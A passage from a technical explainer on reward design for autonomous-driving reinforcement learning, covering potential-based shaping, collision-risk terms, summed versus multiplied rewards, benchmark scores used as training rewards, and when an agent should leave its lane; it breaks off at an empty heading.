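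For lane position, the potential could be minus the distance from the centreline in metres. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that drifts 1 metre from the centre in one step gets 0.99 × (−1) − 0, or −0.99. If it returns on the next step, it gets 0 − (−1), or +1. The second reward comes one step later, so its discounted value is 0.99 and the two cancel exactly.

If the car stays out longer, it gets 0.01 points for each step it waits, but the +1 for returning is discounted further, and the total is again zero. The agent gets immediate feedback when it drifts, with no net gain or loss over the whole excursion.

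The same cancellation happens over a full drive. The middle terms disappear in pairs, which leaves only the two ends, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out:

shaped return = original return + γᵀ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

T is the number of steps. The agent does not choose its first state, so the term for that state's potential is the same for every policy. If the potential of the last state is zero, every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. This holds even if the designer is wrong about which states are promising (*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, 2026).

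Designers have to handle the final state of a drive carefully because so many drives end early. The usual solution, given in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to set the potential to zero at every terminal state. Suppose the potential is the percentage of the route completed and the car crashes at 60%. With the potential set to zero, the final step subtracts 60 points, which cancels the bonus for progress. If the software instead calculates the potential from the car's position at the crash, the agent keeps that bonus.

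Ordinary lane and speed terms have no such guarantee. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward can change the best policy, unless the designer can make further assumptions about the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes, and this applies to a bonus for each step the car stays centred in its lane.

The guarantee covers the best policy, but a real training run may end with a much worse one. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), how much the shaping helps depends partly on the agent's initial estimates of future reward. Adding a constant to the potential can make the shaping more effective. This changes the reward by the same small amount at every step and doesn't change which states the shaping favors.

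A more basic limitation of potential-based shaping is that it never changes which policy is optimal, so it can help a car learn to keep its lane only if another part of the reward already makes that worthwhile. Jaeger and colleagues found that the rest of their reward did not. Without the lane factor, their agent still learned to drive, but it ignored lane markings and treated the whole drivable area as one surface. They kept the factor to teach the agent what lane markings are for.

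This is a good reply to part of the objection. Other drivers rely on cars staying in their lanes, so keeping to a lane is a real requirement and belongs in the reward. Rewarding a car for staying exactly in the middle is harder to defend. The nuPlan version, which doesn't penalize the first half metre of deviation, comes closer to rewarding only what other road users need.

### Grading danger before a crash

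Besides penalizing the collision itself, several designs add a term that grows as a crash becomes more likely.

The simplest danger terms use distance. Makantasis and colleagues penalise their motorway car by e^−(gap − minimum safe gap) points for each vehicle in its lane. The penalty is 0.37 points at 1 metre beyond the minimum gap and 0.05 at 3 metres. The formula does not include speed, so the penalty at a given gap is the same whether the vehicles are closing fast or moving apart.

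Time to collision takes speed into account. For two cars in the same lane, it is

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car driving at 15 m/s, 20 metres behind one driving at 10 m/s, has a time to collision of 4 seconds. A designer can subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever this time falls below a threshold, or subtract the inverse of the time, which is 0.25 points at 4 seconds and 1 point at 1 second. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues prefer time to collision to measures based on distance, because a short time nearly always calls for an immediate response, while a short distance may just mean that the cars are in a queue.

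Jaeger and colleagues use a threshold to penalise danger. At each step, the software projects every road user 1 second ahead at constant speed. If the car's outline overlaps another in that projection, the car earns only half its usual points for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. At the agent's average speed of 16.4 km/h, on a one-kilometre route, the car loses about 11 points. With discounting, the loss is about 2.3 points, compared with about 5.6 for a crash that leaves 60% of the route undriven.

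In nuPlan, the halving lasts until the end of the scene. After one near miss, further ones therefore cost the agent nothing extra.

Time to collision also misses some dangers. If two cars travel at the same speed 1 metre apart, the gap never closes and the time to collision is infinite, but the car behind is in danger because the one in front might brake. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety covers this case by assuming worst-case braking. Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) put its stopping distances into the reward instead of a separate safety layer, which makes them a soft constraint.

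Their calculation assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at 8 m/s². The agent's car first accelerates at 6 m/s² for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently, at 4 m/s². The clearance it needs is

clearance = distance covered while reacting + braking distance − braking distance of the car in front

If both cars are travelling at 6 m/s, the agent's car covers 2.07 metres and speeds up to 7.8 m/s while the agent reacts. It then needs 7.8² ÷ (2 × 4), or 7.61 metres, to stop. The car in front needs 6² ÷ (2 × 8), or 2.25 metres. The required clearance is therefore 2.07 + 7.61 − 2.25, or 7.4 metres. For a stationary obstacle, nothing is subtracted, so the required clearance is 9.7 metres.

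A function that Abouelazm and colleagues call a risk field turns the clearance into a penalty:

risk = [(x ÷ rₓ)ᵃ + (y ÷ r_y)ᵇ + 1]⁻⁴

Here x and y are the gaps between the two vehicles along and across the road, and rₓ and r_y are the clearances required in each direction. The risk is 1 when the vehicles touch. If one gap equals its required clearance and the other is zero, the risk is 1 ÷ 2⁴, or about 0.06.

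The exponents a and b are 2 or 4. A higher exponent keeps the risk high over more of the clearance. At half the clearance, the risk is 0.78 with an exponent of 4 and 0.41 with an exponent of 2. The higher exponent applies along the road for a car in front, and across the road for oncoming cars and stationary obstacles, which the agent has to pass at the side.

The software calculates the risk twice, once with the stopping distances and once with fixed clearances of 2 metres along the road and half a metre across it, and averages the two results. If several road users are nearby, it counts only the one that poses the greatest risk.

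When paths cross at a junction, time to collision replaces the stopping distances. The software draws a circle around each vehicle, assumes that both accelerate towards each other, and takes minus the base-10 logarithm of this time to collision divided by 7 seconds. This gives 0 at 7 seconds or more, 0.30 at 3.5 seconds, and its maximum of 1 at 0.7 seconds or less.

### Testing the danger term at junctions

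Abouelazm and colleagues tested the risk field at CARLA junctions without traffic lights. They trained agents with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each available action. The agent used a camera image and laser scans to choose a speed and a position in the lane, and conventional software steered the car accordingly. They trained the agents at seven junctions and tested them at three others. Vehicles and obstacles appeared at random, at 50%, 75% or 100% of the maximum density.

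The agents differed only in their rewards. The basic reward covered traffic rules and progress. A second version added the lane and speed terms and a small penalty for uncomfortable driving, and a third added the risk field to the second. The table gives the percentage of test drives that ended in each way. Almost all the other drives reached the goal.

| Density | Outcome | Basic reward | With lane, speed and comfort | With risk field added |
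|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Collision | 42.5 | 35.5 | 19.6 |
| 50% | Left the road | 23.2 | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| 75% | Collision | 55.6 | 53.9 | 30.5 |
| 75% | Left the road | 17.7 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| 100% | Collision | 61.9 | 62.7 | 38.8 |
| 100% | Left the road | 16.7 | 0.0 | 12.8 |

The lane, speed and comfort terms almost eliminated drives that left the road, which helped raise the success rate from 34.2% to 64.0% at the lowest traffic density. They had much less effect on collisions, and they made no real difference in the densest traffic.

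The risk field reduced collisions at every density, by 21 percentage points on average compared with the second reward. It did so without simply slowing the car down. At the lowest density, average speed rose from 3.26 to 3.47 m/s. In the densest traffic, it fell only slightly, from 2.91 to 2.78 m/s, while the success rate rose from 36.3% to 48.4%.

These crash rates are still very high, even for difficult junctions. The experiment is good evidence that grading danger helps, but it did not include a simple time-to-collision penalty for comparison, so it doesn't show that the stopping distances and the risk formula are worth their extra complexity.

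With the risk field, the car also began leaving the road again, more often in denser traffic. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. The exits suggest that the car sometimes steered too far away from other vehicles. In the densest traffic, collisions fell by 23.9 percentage points but road exits rose by 12.8, offsetting about half of the improvement.

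The sizes of the terms fit this explanation. The risk field can subtract up to 1 point per step, while a car a full lane's width from the centre loses only 0.125 points per step for its position. The risk field covers vehicles and obstacles but not the edge of the road, and the 50-point penalty for leaving the road applies only once the car has left it. The graded penalty can therefore grow much larger as the car approaches another vehicle than as it drifts towards the edge of the road.

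## Adding or multiplying the terms

A reward function must combine its terms into a single number at every step. Most designers multiply each term by a weight and add the results. Some multiply the terms together instead, so that a violation scales down the reward for that step. The choice affects how much a violation can lower the reward and how much reward a stationary car receives. In some experiments, it may have determined whether the agent learned to drive at all.

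### A weighted sum

The seven-term reward with the 200-point collision penalty comes from Chen, Li and Tomizuka's *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and other groups have since reused it. The table lists its terms, with angles in radians and speeds in metres per second.

| Term | Points per step | At 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | + speed | +8 |
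| Collision | −200 | −200 |
| Driving faster than 8 m/s | −10 | 0 |
| Outside the lane | −1 | −1 |
| Steering | −5 × angle² | −0.05 at an angle of 0.1 |
| Sideways acceleration | −0.2 × angle × speed² | −1.28 at an angle of 0.1 |
| Every step | −0.1 | −0.1 |

On a straight road, a car in its lane at 8 m/s earns 7.9 points per step, so the collision penalty equals the reward from about 25 steps of normal driving. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so this is about 2.5 seconds, or 20 metres. Leaving the lane subtracts an eighth of what the speed term adds.

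The car keeps each action for four steps. Knox and colleagues report that in an earlier design from 2019, the agent received the sum of the four rewards at each decision. If the 2020 version does the same, a collision subtracts about as much as six decisions earn. The 2019 penalty was far weaker, since a collision subtracted 10 points and the car could earn at most 4.9 per step. It cancelled about a fifth of a second of driving.

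The weights also create trade-offs that are easy to overlook. Steering at 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) at 8 m/s reduces the reward by 1.33 points per step, more than being outside the lane does. The speeding penalty is flat while the speed term keeps growing, so above 18 m/s (65 km/h) the car gets more reward than it does at the desired speed.

A collision penalty equal to the reward for 2.5 seconds of driving would be a weak deterrent by itself. If the collision also ends the drive, most of the deterrent comes from the future reward the car loses. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Mu and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which collisions end the drive. With its discount factor of 0.99, a car that would otherwise have kept going at 8 m/s loses up to 790 points, almost four times the penalty.

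### Adding more terms to the sum

Gao and colleagues added two terms to the function. One subtracts the number of metres between the car and the lane centre. The other subtracts 10 points per step if the car is less than 8 metres behind another vehicle, centre to centre, and isn't braking hard. At 8 m/s, a car that follows too closely without braking hard loses about 2 points per step overall instead of earning 7.9.

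They warn against a large penalty for leaving the lane, because the agent may learn to wait until the time limit instead of driving. An untrained car constantly drifts out of its lane. Suppose it drives at 2 m/s and the lane penalty is 5 points per step. It loses 3.1 points per step when it drives outside its lane and only 0.1 when it stands still, so early in training it scores better by not moving.

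The learning algorithm also matters. In tests on random roads, a car trained with SAC, a standard algorithm, failed to finish 41% of drives even though it didn't crash or leave the lane. With Gao and colleagues' method, the figure was 0.3%.

*Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Chen et al., 2024) adds larger safety terms to the same function. The agent loses 200 points for every step in which the time to collision with a vehicle ahead is below a threshold, 50 for a similar danger at the side, and 2 for jerky steering. An agent that spends two steps below the time-to-collision threshold therefore loses 400 points, twice the collision penalty.

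With the new terms, the agent completed 38% of episodes on random routes in the town where it trained, up from 24%, and its rate of leaving the road fell from 21% to 6%. But its average return under the original seven terms fell from 425 to 342, so it had become worse by the original measure.

Designers often add terms to correct behaviour that the existing terms allow. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* began with one term for speed and one for lane position. The car weaved around the lane centre because small swings received almost as much reward as driving straight, so the researchers added a third term for heading.

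Sums do have a practical advantage over products. The expected return of a sum is the sum of the expected returns of its parts, so software can estimate each part separately. This allowed Cai and Hsu to predict collision penalties separately from everything else.

### How a sum can pay a car to wait

Roach, the earlier CARLA agent, learned from a sum of this kind, with rewards for matching a desired speed, position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues traced its tendency to wait at green lights to the speed term. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car receives the full speed reward at every step. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly. A car that waits through the green phase loses a little reward until the light turns red again, and it avoids the risk of a collision at the junction.

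Many training runs got past this stage, but the finished agents still slowed down as they approached green lights. In one recorded example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 m/s before the light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume it slowed down to arrive when the light was next red.

The loophole exists because the total reward has no upper limit. A car that stays longer at red lights collects more points, and no other term subtracts them.

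### Progress multiplied by factors

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a formula that has only one source of positive reward:

reward = progress × factor₁ × factor₂ × … − terminal penalty

Progress is the percentage of the route the car completes during the step. Each factor stands for one soft constraint and lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 while the car meets the constraint and lower while it doesn't. Violating a hard constraint ends the drive, sometimes with the small terminal penalty.

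The lane, speeding and time-to-collision factors have the shapes described earlier. A further factor covers comfort:

comfort factor = 1 − 0.5 × (number of limits broken) ÷ 6

The six limits apply to acceleration along and across the road, two measures of jerk (how quickly acceleration changes), and the rate and acceleration of turning.

Suppose a car is half a metre off-centre in a 3.5-metre lane, drives 3 km/h over the limit and breaks two of the comfort limits. Multiplying its factors of 0.71, 0.625 and 0.83 gives it 37% of the points for its progress. Subtracting the three shortfalls from 1 instead would give it only 17%. Under multiplication, each further violation removes a fraction of the remaining reward, so it lowers the reward by less than it would alone. Once one factor is zero, the others have no effect. For example, a car in an oncoming lane already earns nothing, so speeding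 there doesn't lower its reward at that moment.

Multiplication also limits the penalty for a soft violation to the progress reward the car would have earned during it. On a one-kilometre route, 20 metres of driving earn up to 2 points, so the car can lose at most 2 points over that distance, however many soft constraints it violates. Adding another soft constraint does not raise this limit, whereas in a sum each new penalty increases the most that the car can lose.

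When the car is at a standstill, soft violations do not reduce its reward, because the factors multiply zero progress. A car that stops across two lanes loses no reward for its position, however long it stays there. Braking sharply to a halt would also go largely unpunished, so Jaeger and colleagues extend the comfort penalty over later steps, as they do the time-to-collision penalty. The penalty then still reduces the reward once the car moves off. These two penalties can exceed the ceiling.

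Factors of zero cause a different problem early in training. An untrained agent steers and brakes almost at random, so it constantly breaks comfort limits. If the comfort factor fell to zero, the agent would receive no reward however far it drove, and moving would be rewarded no more than standing still. The factor therefore never falls below 0.5. The team also set loose comfort limits in CARLA, allowing braking of up to 20 m/s² compared with about 4 m/s² in nuPlan, and they acknowledge that the result might be uncomfortable in a real car.

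The fixed total of 100 points for the route also closes Roach's loophole, since waiting earns nothing. A drive without infractions earns both the highest possible reward and the highest CARLA driving score, which was one of the team's aims. The two measures can still rank imperfect drives differently. A car that crashes after a tenth of its route ends its training drive with at most 9 points. In the benchmark, the car may continue after the crash and can still score about 65 if it completes the route.

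### Comparing the two rewards in CARLA

Jaeger and colleagues trained agents with Roach's summed reward and with their own, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They varied the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps averaged over in each network update. Each agent learned from 10 million steps. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the driving score over five training runs.

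| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's sum | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Progress times factors | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With small mini-batches, the summed reward worked better. Its terms give the agent feedback on speed, position and heading at every step, which makes it easier to identify good actions.

With large mini-batches, the agent trained on the sum hardly learned to drive. On many routes it stood still, which earned good position and heading rewards and lost only the speed reward. By the end of training, it had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that averaging over more steps removes the random variation that would otherwise move the agent out of such a local optimum, but they did not test this separately.

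At the better setting for each reward, the scores are 38 and 34, a small gap given the variation between runs. The new reward also improved with larger mini-batches, which matters more because larger mini-batches allow many simulators to collect data in parallel. The team then increased training from 10 million to 300 million steps and the mini-batch size from 1,024 to 16,384. The driving score rose from 31 to 64, and route completion from 63% to 82%. The starting score was 31 instead of 38 mainly because the team had given the agent a wider but coarser view of the road, which made learning harder at first. Training took a week on one machine with eight GPUs.

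On the same benchmark, Roach scored 22 with its published settings and the rebuilt Think2Drive scored 7. The new agent collided with vehicles about 85% less often than Roach. PDM-Lite, a planner built from hand-written rules, scored 73, higher than the new agent, but it knows in advance which dangerous situation is coming.

These results don't isolate the effect of multiplying. The new reward also dropped the rule-based targets for speed, position and heading, and it made progress the only source of points. A summed reward built from progress and a few penalties might have avoided the same problem. The team also didn't train Roach's reward for 300 million steps, so the gap between 22 and 64 also reflects more data and other changes. The choice of algorithm may matter too. PPO learns from rewards added up over many steps, and Jaeger and colleagues caution that algorithms that rely on step-by-step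 estimates of future reward may struggle with so little local feedback.

### Adding the soft terms in nuPlan

A second experiment comes closer to a direct comparison. Jaeger and colleagues trained an agent in nuPlan with the multiplied reward, plus a bonus for surviving each step. They then trained a variant that added together route progress, time to collision, speed and comfort in the 5:5:4:2 proportions of nuPlan's own score. In traffic that replays recordings, the first agent scored 91.25 and the variant 93.87. In traffic that reacts to the car, they scored 90.60 and 93.12. The variant was the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, in both kinds of traffic.

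The variant also trained for twice as many steps, a billion instead of 500 million, so the sum may not explain the whole gain. The largest change was in comfort, which rose from 89.1 to 97.1 in replayed traffic. Comfort counts for two sixteenths of the soft part of the score, so this rise accounts for about 1 of the 2.6 points gained. The collision score barely changed, from 97.4 to 97.2.

In CARLA, preliminary experiments with the same kind of sum gave worse results. A stationary car gets perfect scores for time to collision, speed and comfort, which make up 69% of the reward, so an agent can earn most of the reward without learning to drive. This is harder in nuPlan, because each scene starts at the speed of the recorded human driver and a car that stops may get hit by replayed traffic. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the summed version only for getting the highest score in nuPlan.

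### Benchmark scores that work as rewards

nuPlan's score uses both methods, since it multiplies a weighted average by gates, which are factors that can cancel the whole score. Besides the gate for collisions, it has gates for leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and failing to make progress. The last of these stops a parked car from collecting points for safety and comfort.

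*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark with a simpler score of the same form, called the PDM score after the Predictive Driver Model, the planner it comes from. The driving model sees real camera images and plans a path for the next four seconds. The simulator then follows the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements:

PDM score = collision gate × road gate × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

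Each part of the score lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply the result by 100. Colliding with a moving road user or leaving the road reduces the score to zero, while hitting a static object halves it. Progress is measured as a fraction of the distance a rule-based planner could safely cover. Time to collision and comfort are pass-or-fail tests.

The gates matter more than the exact weights, at least for ranking models. The top three entries in the 2024 NAVSIM competition kept their places when the organisers gave the three averaged terms equal weight. But the score has no gate for progress, so a stationary car that plans to stay where it is can score 7 ÷ 12, or 58 points, even when it could safely have driven on.

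*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out that the software has to multiply the terms within each scene before it averages over scenes. If a car collides in one scene and leaves the road in another, it scores zero in both. Averaging each gate over the two scenes first would give 0.5 for both gates, and their product would wrongly leave the car with a quarter of the points.

HUGSIM, another benchmark, applies its gates at every step. According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a collision cancels only that step's score, and HUGSIM then averages the step scores over the drive and multiplies the result by the share of the route completed. A collision in one step out of a hundred therefore lowers the final score by about 1%, unless it also stops the car from finishing the route.

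### Training driving models on the PDM score

Since 2025, several research teams have used the PDM score as a reward for end-to-end models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path. The model first learns to imitate human drivers. It then proposes a group of paths for the same scene, and the simulator scores each one. Training makes the paths that score above the group's average more likely. This method is called GRPO. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026), for example, used groups of 15 paths.

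Gates can make this kind of training difficult. If every path in a group hits something, all of them score zero, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the scene.

GRPO's scaling causes a further problem because it divides each path's distance from the group's average score by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of the paths in one scene crash and score 0, while the others score 0.9. In a second scene, half score 0.88 and half score 0.90. After the division, both scenes influence training equally strongly, although only the first involves a crash.

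*NoRD* (2026) compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which leaves out this division. GRPO reached a PDM score of 77.2 and Dr. GRPO 85.6. GRPO improved mainly in scenes where the paths scored alike and were already good, while Dr. GRPO did better where the scores varied more.

Other models gained less because they started from a higher score. *ReCogDrive* (2025) reported a gain of 2.8 points, to 89.6. Recorded human drivers score about 95 on the same kind of scenes.

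A learned model can also replace the simulator. *DriveReward* (2026) trained a network on nuPlan data to predict the PDM score and used its predictions as the reward. This raised a model's driving score from 40.2 to 51.4 on Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on CARLA. Bench2Drive is a harder test than scoring a fixed four-second plan because its simulator responds to the agent's actions.

### What higher scores can hide

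In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) checked whether models trained this way also drive better in ways the score doesn't measure. They ran the released models themselves, so their scores differ slightly from those in the original papers. The table shows each model before and after reinforcement learning. Lane keeping and driving direction are scored out of 100. Heading jitter measures how much the planned path wobbles, in radians.

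| Model | PDM score | Lane keeping | Driving direction | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 86.3 → 90.5 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 86.9 → 90.3 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
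| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Four of the five models scored higher but kept their lanes less well and planned less steady paths. The fifth, NoRD, improved on all four measures. It had more room to improve because it started from a much lower score. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may help keep its plans steady. Qwen-Drive changed least among the other four, possibly because its reward included a term for staying close to the human driver's path. The DiffusionDrive comparison uses two released versions, so other changes between them may have contributed.

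This is partly because the PDM score gives driving direction no weight. Zhu and colleagues took 42 planned paths and shifted each sideways into a lane for oncoming traffic, keeping the speed the same and choosing cases without a collision. The shifted cars travelled an average of 8.8 metres the wrong way, but the mean score changed by 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The pass-or-fail comfort test contributes very little either. Models failed it in only 0.14% of cases, so nearly every path receives the full two twelfths, and the test does almost nothing during training to make the ride smoother. The simulator also measures comfort after a controller has steered the simulated car along the path as a real car would drive it, which smooths the motion. When the researchers removed about 70% of the wobble from DiffusionDrive's plans, the average score changed by less than 0.01. Replacing the comfort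 test with a graded one did not remove the model's advantage over its earlier version, since the graded test still measured the smoothed motion.

NAVSIM's second version closes some of these gaps by adding gates for driving direction and traffic lights, and by including lane keeping and two new comfort measures in the weighted average. It also waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene, as *SafeDrive* (2026) explains. This avoids penalizing a model for labelling errors or sensible exceptions to a rule, but it also removes the penalty when the human drove badly.

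When Zhu and colleagues rescored the same paths with the second version, the smaller ReCogDrive model's gain fell from 4.2 points to 1.9. DiffusionDrive's gain fell from 2.9 points to 0.3, too small to distinguish from chance. NoRD's gain fell from 10.8 points to 9.7.

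## Working out when the agent will leave its lane to avoid a crash

Suppose the truck in the earlier example has only just stopped and the car is close behind it. If the car brakes in its lane, it hits the truck with probability p. If it swerves into the empty lane, it certainly avoids the truck but loses s points in soft penalties. V is the reward the car could still earn on the rest of the drive, and C is the terminal penalty for a collision. The average returns are

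return from braking = (1 − p) × V − p × C

return from swerving = V − s

The first line assumes that the truck eventually drives on. The car then earns its remaining points late but in full, because the example has no discounting. The formula ignores the few points the car loses while slowing down. Swerving has the higher return when

p × (V + C) > s

The left side is the average loss from a collision. The agent does better by leaving its lane when the collision risk is above a threshold of s / (V + C). Going around the truck loses 4 points. With 100 points still to earn, the threshold is 4% if there is no terminal penalty, 2% if the penalty is 100 points, and 0.04% if it is 10,000.

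The threshold also changes during the drive, because V shrinks as the car nears its destination.

| Reward still to come | C = 0 | C = 100 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 4% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 50 points | 8% | 2.7% | 0.04% |
| 10 points | 40% | 3.6% | 0.04% |

Without a terminal penalty, a car 10 seconds from its destination earns more reward by accepting a 39% risk of hitting the truck than by crossing the line. A terminal penalty of 100 points makes crossing the better choice whenever the risk is above 4%, at any point in the drive.

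If the truck never moves, the collision risk hardly matters, because the car earns nothing more by stopping safely behind it and 96 points by going around it.

Knox and colleagues recommend calculating thresholds of this kind, which they call indifference points, to check how much risk an agent would take under a reward function. Their method compares an option whose outcome is certain with a gamble that can end well or badly. Here, swerving is the certain option and braking is the gamble.

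### The threshold under a published reward

Under the CARLA reward of Jaeger and colleagues, a car earns nothing for the distance it covers in an oncoming lane. Suppose 60% of a one-kilometre route remains and the car swerves into that lane for 5 metres, or 0.5% of the route. It loses 0.5 points, while a collision would lose it 61, so swerving gives a higher expected reward if it removes a collision risk of more than 0.5 ÷ 61, or about 0.8%. A 4-second detour covers about 18 metres at the agent's average speed, which loses 1.8 points and raises this threshold to 3%.

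These figures weight later points the same as immediate ones. Knox and colleagues also leave out discounting when they judge a reward function, but the agent was trained with discounting, which reduces the value of the rest of the drive from 60 points to about 4.6. The penalty for the swerve stays nearly the same because it comes at once. If the truck moves off immediately, the threshold with discounting is about 9% for the short swerve and 27% for the 4-second detour. The trained agent therefore has reason to take much larger risks than it would without discounting.

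Because of discounting, waiting also lowers the car's return. The car earns no reward behind the truck or in the oncoming lane, so four seconds in either place loses it the same 1.5 discounted points. Braking can also trigger the time-to-collision penalty for a near miss, even if the car stops in time.

If b is the number of points the car loses even when it stops in time, swerving is better when

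p × (V + C) + (1 − p) × b > s

When b is larger than s, a safe swerve is better no matter how small the collision risk is. The agent loses about 2.3 discounted points for a near miss on this route, more than for either detour, so it has a reason to go around the truck even if it is sure it can stop.

### Why designers want the agent to break soft constraints

Jaeger and colleagues intend the agent to break soft constraints when this avoids a collision. Similarly, *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* uses a 200-point collision penalty that is meant to let the car leave its lane when necessary.

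This choice reflects the purpose of lane markings, which is to keep vehicles apart. A car gains nothing by staying in its lane if it runs into a truck. If crossing the line ended the drive, the agent would lose the same future reward by going around the truck as by hitting it, so it would have much less reason to avoid the crash.

A soft constraint still needs some weight. If s were zero, the agent would leave its lane for even the slightest reduction in risk, and other drivers could not predict where the car would go.

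### Exceptions in traffic law

Traffic law also lets drivers cross lines, but only for certain purposes. Under rule 129 in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, British drivers must not cross double white lines when the nearer line is solid, except to enter a side road or premises when it is safe. If necessary, and if the road is clear, they may also cross to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less.

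Some rules mention collisions directly. The Hong Kong Transport Department allows drivers to cross double white lines to avoid an accident. Commercial Motor's 1968 article *double white lines* lists the same exception in the British rule of the time.

Going around the stopped truck is therefore legal in Britain if the road is clear. A reward function with a fixed penalty for leaving the lane can also lead the car to go around the truck, but it does not limit the car's reasons for crossing the line. If staying behind a car doing 20 mph lost more than 4 points, the car in the example would also cross a solid line to overtake it, which Rule 129 does not allow.

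The reward also treats "if the road is clear" differently. If it penalises only collisions, an oncoming driver who brakes hard to make room has no effect on the agent's return. Rule 133 of the Highway Code is stricter about changing lanes, since drivers must first make sure they will not force anyone else to change course or speed.

The law and the reward also treat the pavement differently. Rule 145 bans driving on it except in an emergency or to reach a property. Jaeger and colleagues put it in the same category as an oncoming lane, and the car earns no progress points on either. If a truck blocks the lane and traffic is approaching, the agent may therefore score best by passing the truck on the pavement. The pavement's factor is already zero, so lowering it is not an option. The designer could instead make the oncoming lane the better choice by giving it a small positive factor or by adding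 a separate penalty for the pavement.

Drivers should also try to avoid having to choose between a crash and a swerve. Rule 126 advises them to drive at a speed that lets them stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. A reward function can encourage this too, because the collision risk p depends on how fast the car approaches. If V and C are both 100 and late braking carries a 5% risk, braking late loses 10 points on average and swerving loses 4. Slowing down earlier is better than either if it removes the risk and loses only 2 points. The agent can learn to do this in training because it learns from the whole approach as well as the last second.

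### Training an agent to use a legal exception

In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained agents on a similar exception in German law, which normally forbids drivers to cross a solid line but allows it when something blocks their lane. They built 1,000 CARLA scenarios, each with an 80-metre route and an object somewhere in the car's lane, and used 800 for training.

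Their reward penalises a planned path that collides with something, leaves the lane or leaves the road. The lane and road penalties grow with the distance travelled. When the car approaches an obstacle, the software cuts these two penalties to a tenth but leaves the collision penalty unchanged. For example, driving 20 metres outside the lane normally loses the car 20 points, before a further scaling factor, but only 2 points near an obstacle.

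This divides s in the inequality by ten, which lowers the threshold by the same factor. In the truck example with a 100-point terminal penalty, the threshold would drop from 2% to 0.2%. A larger collision penalty could lower it as much, but would do so everywhere on the route. Bogdoll and colleagues keep the full lane penalty on clear roads, where the car has no good reason to leave its lane.

The team trained the agent for 40,000 steps in total, using ordinary driving for the first 3,000 and then introducing the blocked lanes. Agents that controlled acceleration and steering directly could not handle the scenarios, and the changing reward made no clear difference to their results. Results improved when the agent chose a sideways position on the road and conventional software planned a smooth path to it. This version used DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that builds a model of how the world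 responds to the agent's actions. Adding the changing reward improved the results further, and the agent then handled most scenarios.

In most of the failures, the car returned to its original lane too early. The reward may have contributed, because it gives the agent two reasons to move back promptly. The car receives 60 points for finishing the route in the correct lane and 10 for finishing in the wrong one, and the lane penalty returns to full size once the car is clear of the obstacle.

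The team fixed the successful agents' speed to simplify the task, so these agents could not stop behind the obstacle. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to go around an obstacle and return to its lane, but it doesn't test whether the agent would choose correctly between swerving and braking.

The method also depends on recognising when the exception applies. Bogdoll and colleagues took this information directly from the simulator. On a real road, a detector that missed the obstacle would leave the full lane penalty in place, and a false alarm would lower the penalty when there was no reason to leave the lane. The exception applies whether or not the other lane is clear, so only the collision penalty discourages the agent from pulling out in front of an oncoming car.

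### Swerving when there is almost no risk

A very large terminal penalty makes the agent leave its lane too readily. Suppose C is 10,000 and the car passes a row of parked vans. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.1% chance of a collision at each van, perhaps because someone steps out. Staying therefore loses about 10 points per van on average, while moving into the next lane loses only 4. With 20 vans along the route, the car would spend 80 of its 100 seconds outside its lane to avoid a total collision risk of about 2%.

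Some passengers might accept that exchange if the next lane were always empty. A more serious difficulty is that the agent has to estimate very small risks. At the threshold of 0.04%, braking ends in a collision once in 2,500 attempts, so the agent sees few such collisions to learn from. A small error in its estimate can then decide whether it swerves.

### Swerving into another vehicle

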